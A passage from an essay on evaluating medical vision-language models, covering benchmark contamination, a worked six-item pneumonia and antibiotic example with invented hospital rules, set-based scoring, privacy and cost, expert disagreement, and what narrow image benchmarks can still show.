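| HealthBench and its successor | No | Yes, in some conversations | Yes, in some conversations |

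MedXpertQA-MM combines images, histories and some treatment questions. The evaluation company Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the same style and kept them private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public version and 64.7% on the new one, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from first of five models to third. The new questions may be harder, but the public scores may also be too high because models have seen those questions. Even with new questions, testers can't tell which parts of a question a model used unless they change one part at a time.

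### Six versions of one case

A benchmark could include a set of items about the 68-year-old, with two invented hospital rules. In every item, the patient is alert and has normal breathing, blood pressure and blood urea, so any pneumonia is of low severity. The patient also has no allergies or immune problems. The model receives today's film, a film from three years ago, the symptoms and the hospital's rule.

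The question is always "Does this patient need an antibiotic tonight, and if so, which?" Both hospitals treat for pneumonia if today's film shows an opacity that wasn't on the earlier one and the patient has a fever or cough. Otherwise, they give no antibiotic tonight. Hospital A uses amoxicillin, while Hospital B uses doxycycline because of local resistance.

| Item | Today's film | History | Hospital | Correct answer |
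|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opacity | New fever and cough; earlier film clear | A | Amoxicillin |
| 2 | Opacity | New fever and cough; earlier film clear | B | Doxycycline |
| 3 | Opacity | No symptoms; same opacity three years ago | A | No antibiotic |
| 4 | Opacity | No symptoms; same opacity three years ago | B | No antibiotic |
| 5 | Clear | New fever and cough; earlier film clear | A | No antibiotic |
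| 6 | Clear | New fever and cough; earlier film clear | B | No antibiotic |

Today's film is identical in items 1 to 4, so only the history and the rule can change the answer. A model could get all four right without using the film, by recommending treatment for anyone with a fever. Items 5 and 6 test for this by changing the film. The developers could use a film from another patient or erase the opacity, as Zhou and colleagues did with lesions. The text must not describe today's film, or the model could copy the finding from the text.

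The usual score is the share of items that a model gets right. A set score instead gives one point if the model gets every item in the set right and nothing otherwise. Over M sets it is

S = (1/M) Σⱼ Πₖ cⱼₖ

where cⱼₖ is 1 if the model answers item k of set j correctly and 0 if not. A single wrong answer makes the product for that set zero. The next table applies both scores to models that make no mistakes other than the one described.

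| What the model does | Items right | Item score | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the film, the history and the rule | All six | 100% | 1 |
| Ignores the rule and always chooses amoxicillin for pneumonia | All except 2 | 83% | 0 |
| Ignores the history and treats every opacity | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 67% | 0 |
| Ignores today's film and treats every fever with a cough | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 67% | 0 |
| Always answers "no antibiotic" | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 67% | 0 |

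The model would give the wrong drug to every pneumonia patient at hospital B, yet its score of 83% would look good on a normal leaderboard. On average, guessing among the three answers would get a third of the items right, but the whole set right only once in 729 attempts.

The set score also penalizes ordinary mistakes heavily. A model that was right 90% of the time on each item, independently, would complete only 53% of sets. So testers should also report scores on pairs of items that differ in one input. Items 1 and 2 test the rule, 1 and 3 the history, and 1 and 5 today's film. Because the correct answers in each pair differ, a model that ignores the changed input can't get both right except by luck. Repeating the items would help distinguish luck from consistent failure.

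The symptoms alone distinguish item 1 from item 3, so a model could pass without comparing the two films. To require that comparison, the developers could add a patient with a new opacity but no symptoms, and also ask about follow-up. A new opacity needs follow-up because it might be a tumour, while one that hasn't changed for three years is much less worrying. The developers could also withhold the rule, as in *AusClinBench*, to test whether the model can supply it, or hide the allergy record until the model requests it, as in SDBench.

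### Privacy and cost

Items like these need real films and histories, which hospitals can't freely publish. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals validate public benchmarks on their own records and share only the scores. A hospital could match benchmark questions to its own cases, run several models on both and publish each model's accuracy, along with a measure such as α. Without seeing its records, other hospitals would learn whether the benchmark predicted performance at that hospital.

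MedHELM already does part of this. Fourteen of its 37 datasets are private, and its developers run submitted models on them in their own secure system. The published results compare models with each other but don't show whether a public benchmark predicts a model's accuracy on patients. Outsiders can't inspect private questions for errors, so the hospital would need an independent reviewer to check a sample.

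Running the models is fairly cheap, at an estimated $805 to $1,850 per model for the whole suite, according to MedHELM's developers. Experts' time is the larger problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that automated grading was about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones, but that the expert-written criteria were very expensive.

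Software can do some of the work of building such a benchmark. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to turn the scans and reports of 2,511 cases into about 43,000 questions. Clinicians approved the list of findings and the question templates instead of writing each question, and other hospitals can run the software on their own computers. These are still image questions, though, and models could answer many of the lung questions without the scan, even though the data was private.

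Sets also reuse material, so adding a third hospital's rule to the example gives three more items with no new films. A benchmark of 100 such sets could estimate a set score to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a model that usually ignores one input.

### When experts disagree or the rules change

Doctors often disagree about the best answer to a clinical question. When clinicians rated the same model outputs for MedHELM, their agreement was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel of three language models agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, at 0.47, but agreement doesn't show that either group's ratings were correct.

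In the worked example, some doctors would treat the patient in item 5 despite the clear X-ray, because X-rays can miss pneumonia. The invented rule determines the correct answer for that hospital. Where no rule exists, developers could accept more than one answer or grade the reasoning behind the answer given. Removing every disputed case would be easier, but it would leave out many of the decisions doctors might most want help with.

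Answers can also go out of date. If hospital B switches from doxycycline to another drug, item 2 no longer reflects current practice. It still tests whether a model can follow a supplied rule, because the item includes the old rule. A benchmark that leaves out the rule needs regular updates and a record of each answer's date and source.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, and instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines. This should make the criteria easier to update when a guideline changes, but a mistake in the automated step could affect many items.

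### Results from one hospital

A score from one hospital may not hold at another, but a hospital choosing a model for its own doctors needs a local result. Other hospitals can reuse the design with their own films and rules. *ClinConsensus* takes this approach at a national level, with 2,500 cases based on Chinese practice, because HealthBench does not cover China's guidelines.

The proposal by Alaa and colleagues would be more useful if many hospitals took part. If ten hospitals found that a benchmark ranked models in much the same order as tests on their own cases, an eleventh could reasonably use it to shortlist models. If the order varied, the eleventh would know to run its own test. The hospitals would first have to agree on how to select and grade cases, since a hospital that sampled only difficult cases would report lower scores for every model.

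### What narrow image benchmarks are still good for

When a model fails item 1, the quickest way to check whether it misread the film is still to ask, "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" This check is likely to be useful often, since most of the errors that Yao and colleagues found involved misread images.

Developers can also afford thousands of narrow questions, enough to cover rare findings that would appear in only a few full cases. With new images, checked answers and an image-removed control, a score on them can support several claims:

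- The model recognises the tested findings, in images like those in the test, at a stated rate.
- One model recognises them more reliably than another, provided the difference is larger than chance would explain. A filter such as B-Clean can help with this comparison.
- A new version of a model has become better or worse at the same task.
- A model with a very low score is unsuitable for work that depends on finding those abnormalities unaided.

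Each claim applies only to the kinds of image and finding in the test. For example, a high score for spotting opacities on chest X-rays is not evidence that a model can find cancer in a lymph node or would choose doxycycline at hospital B.
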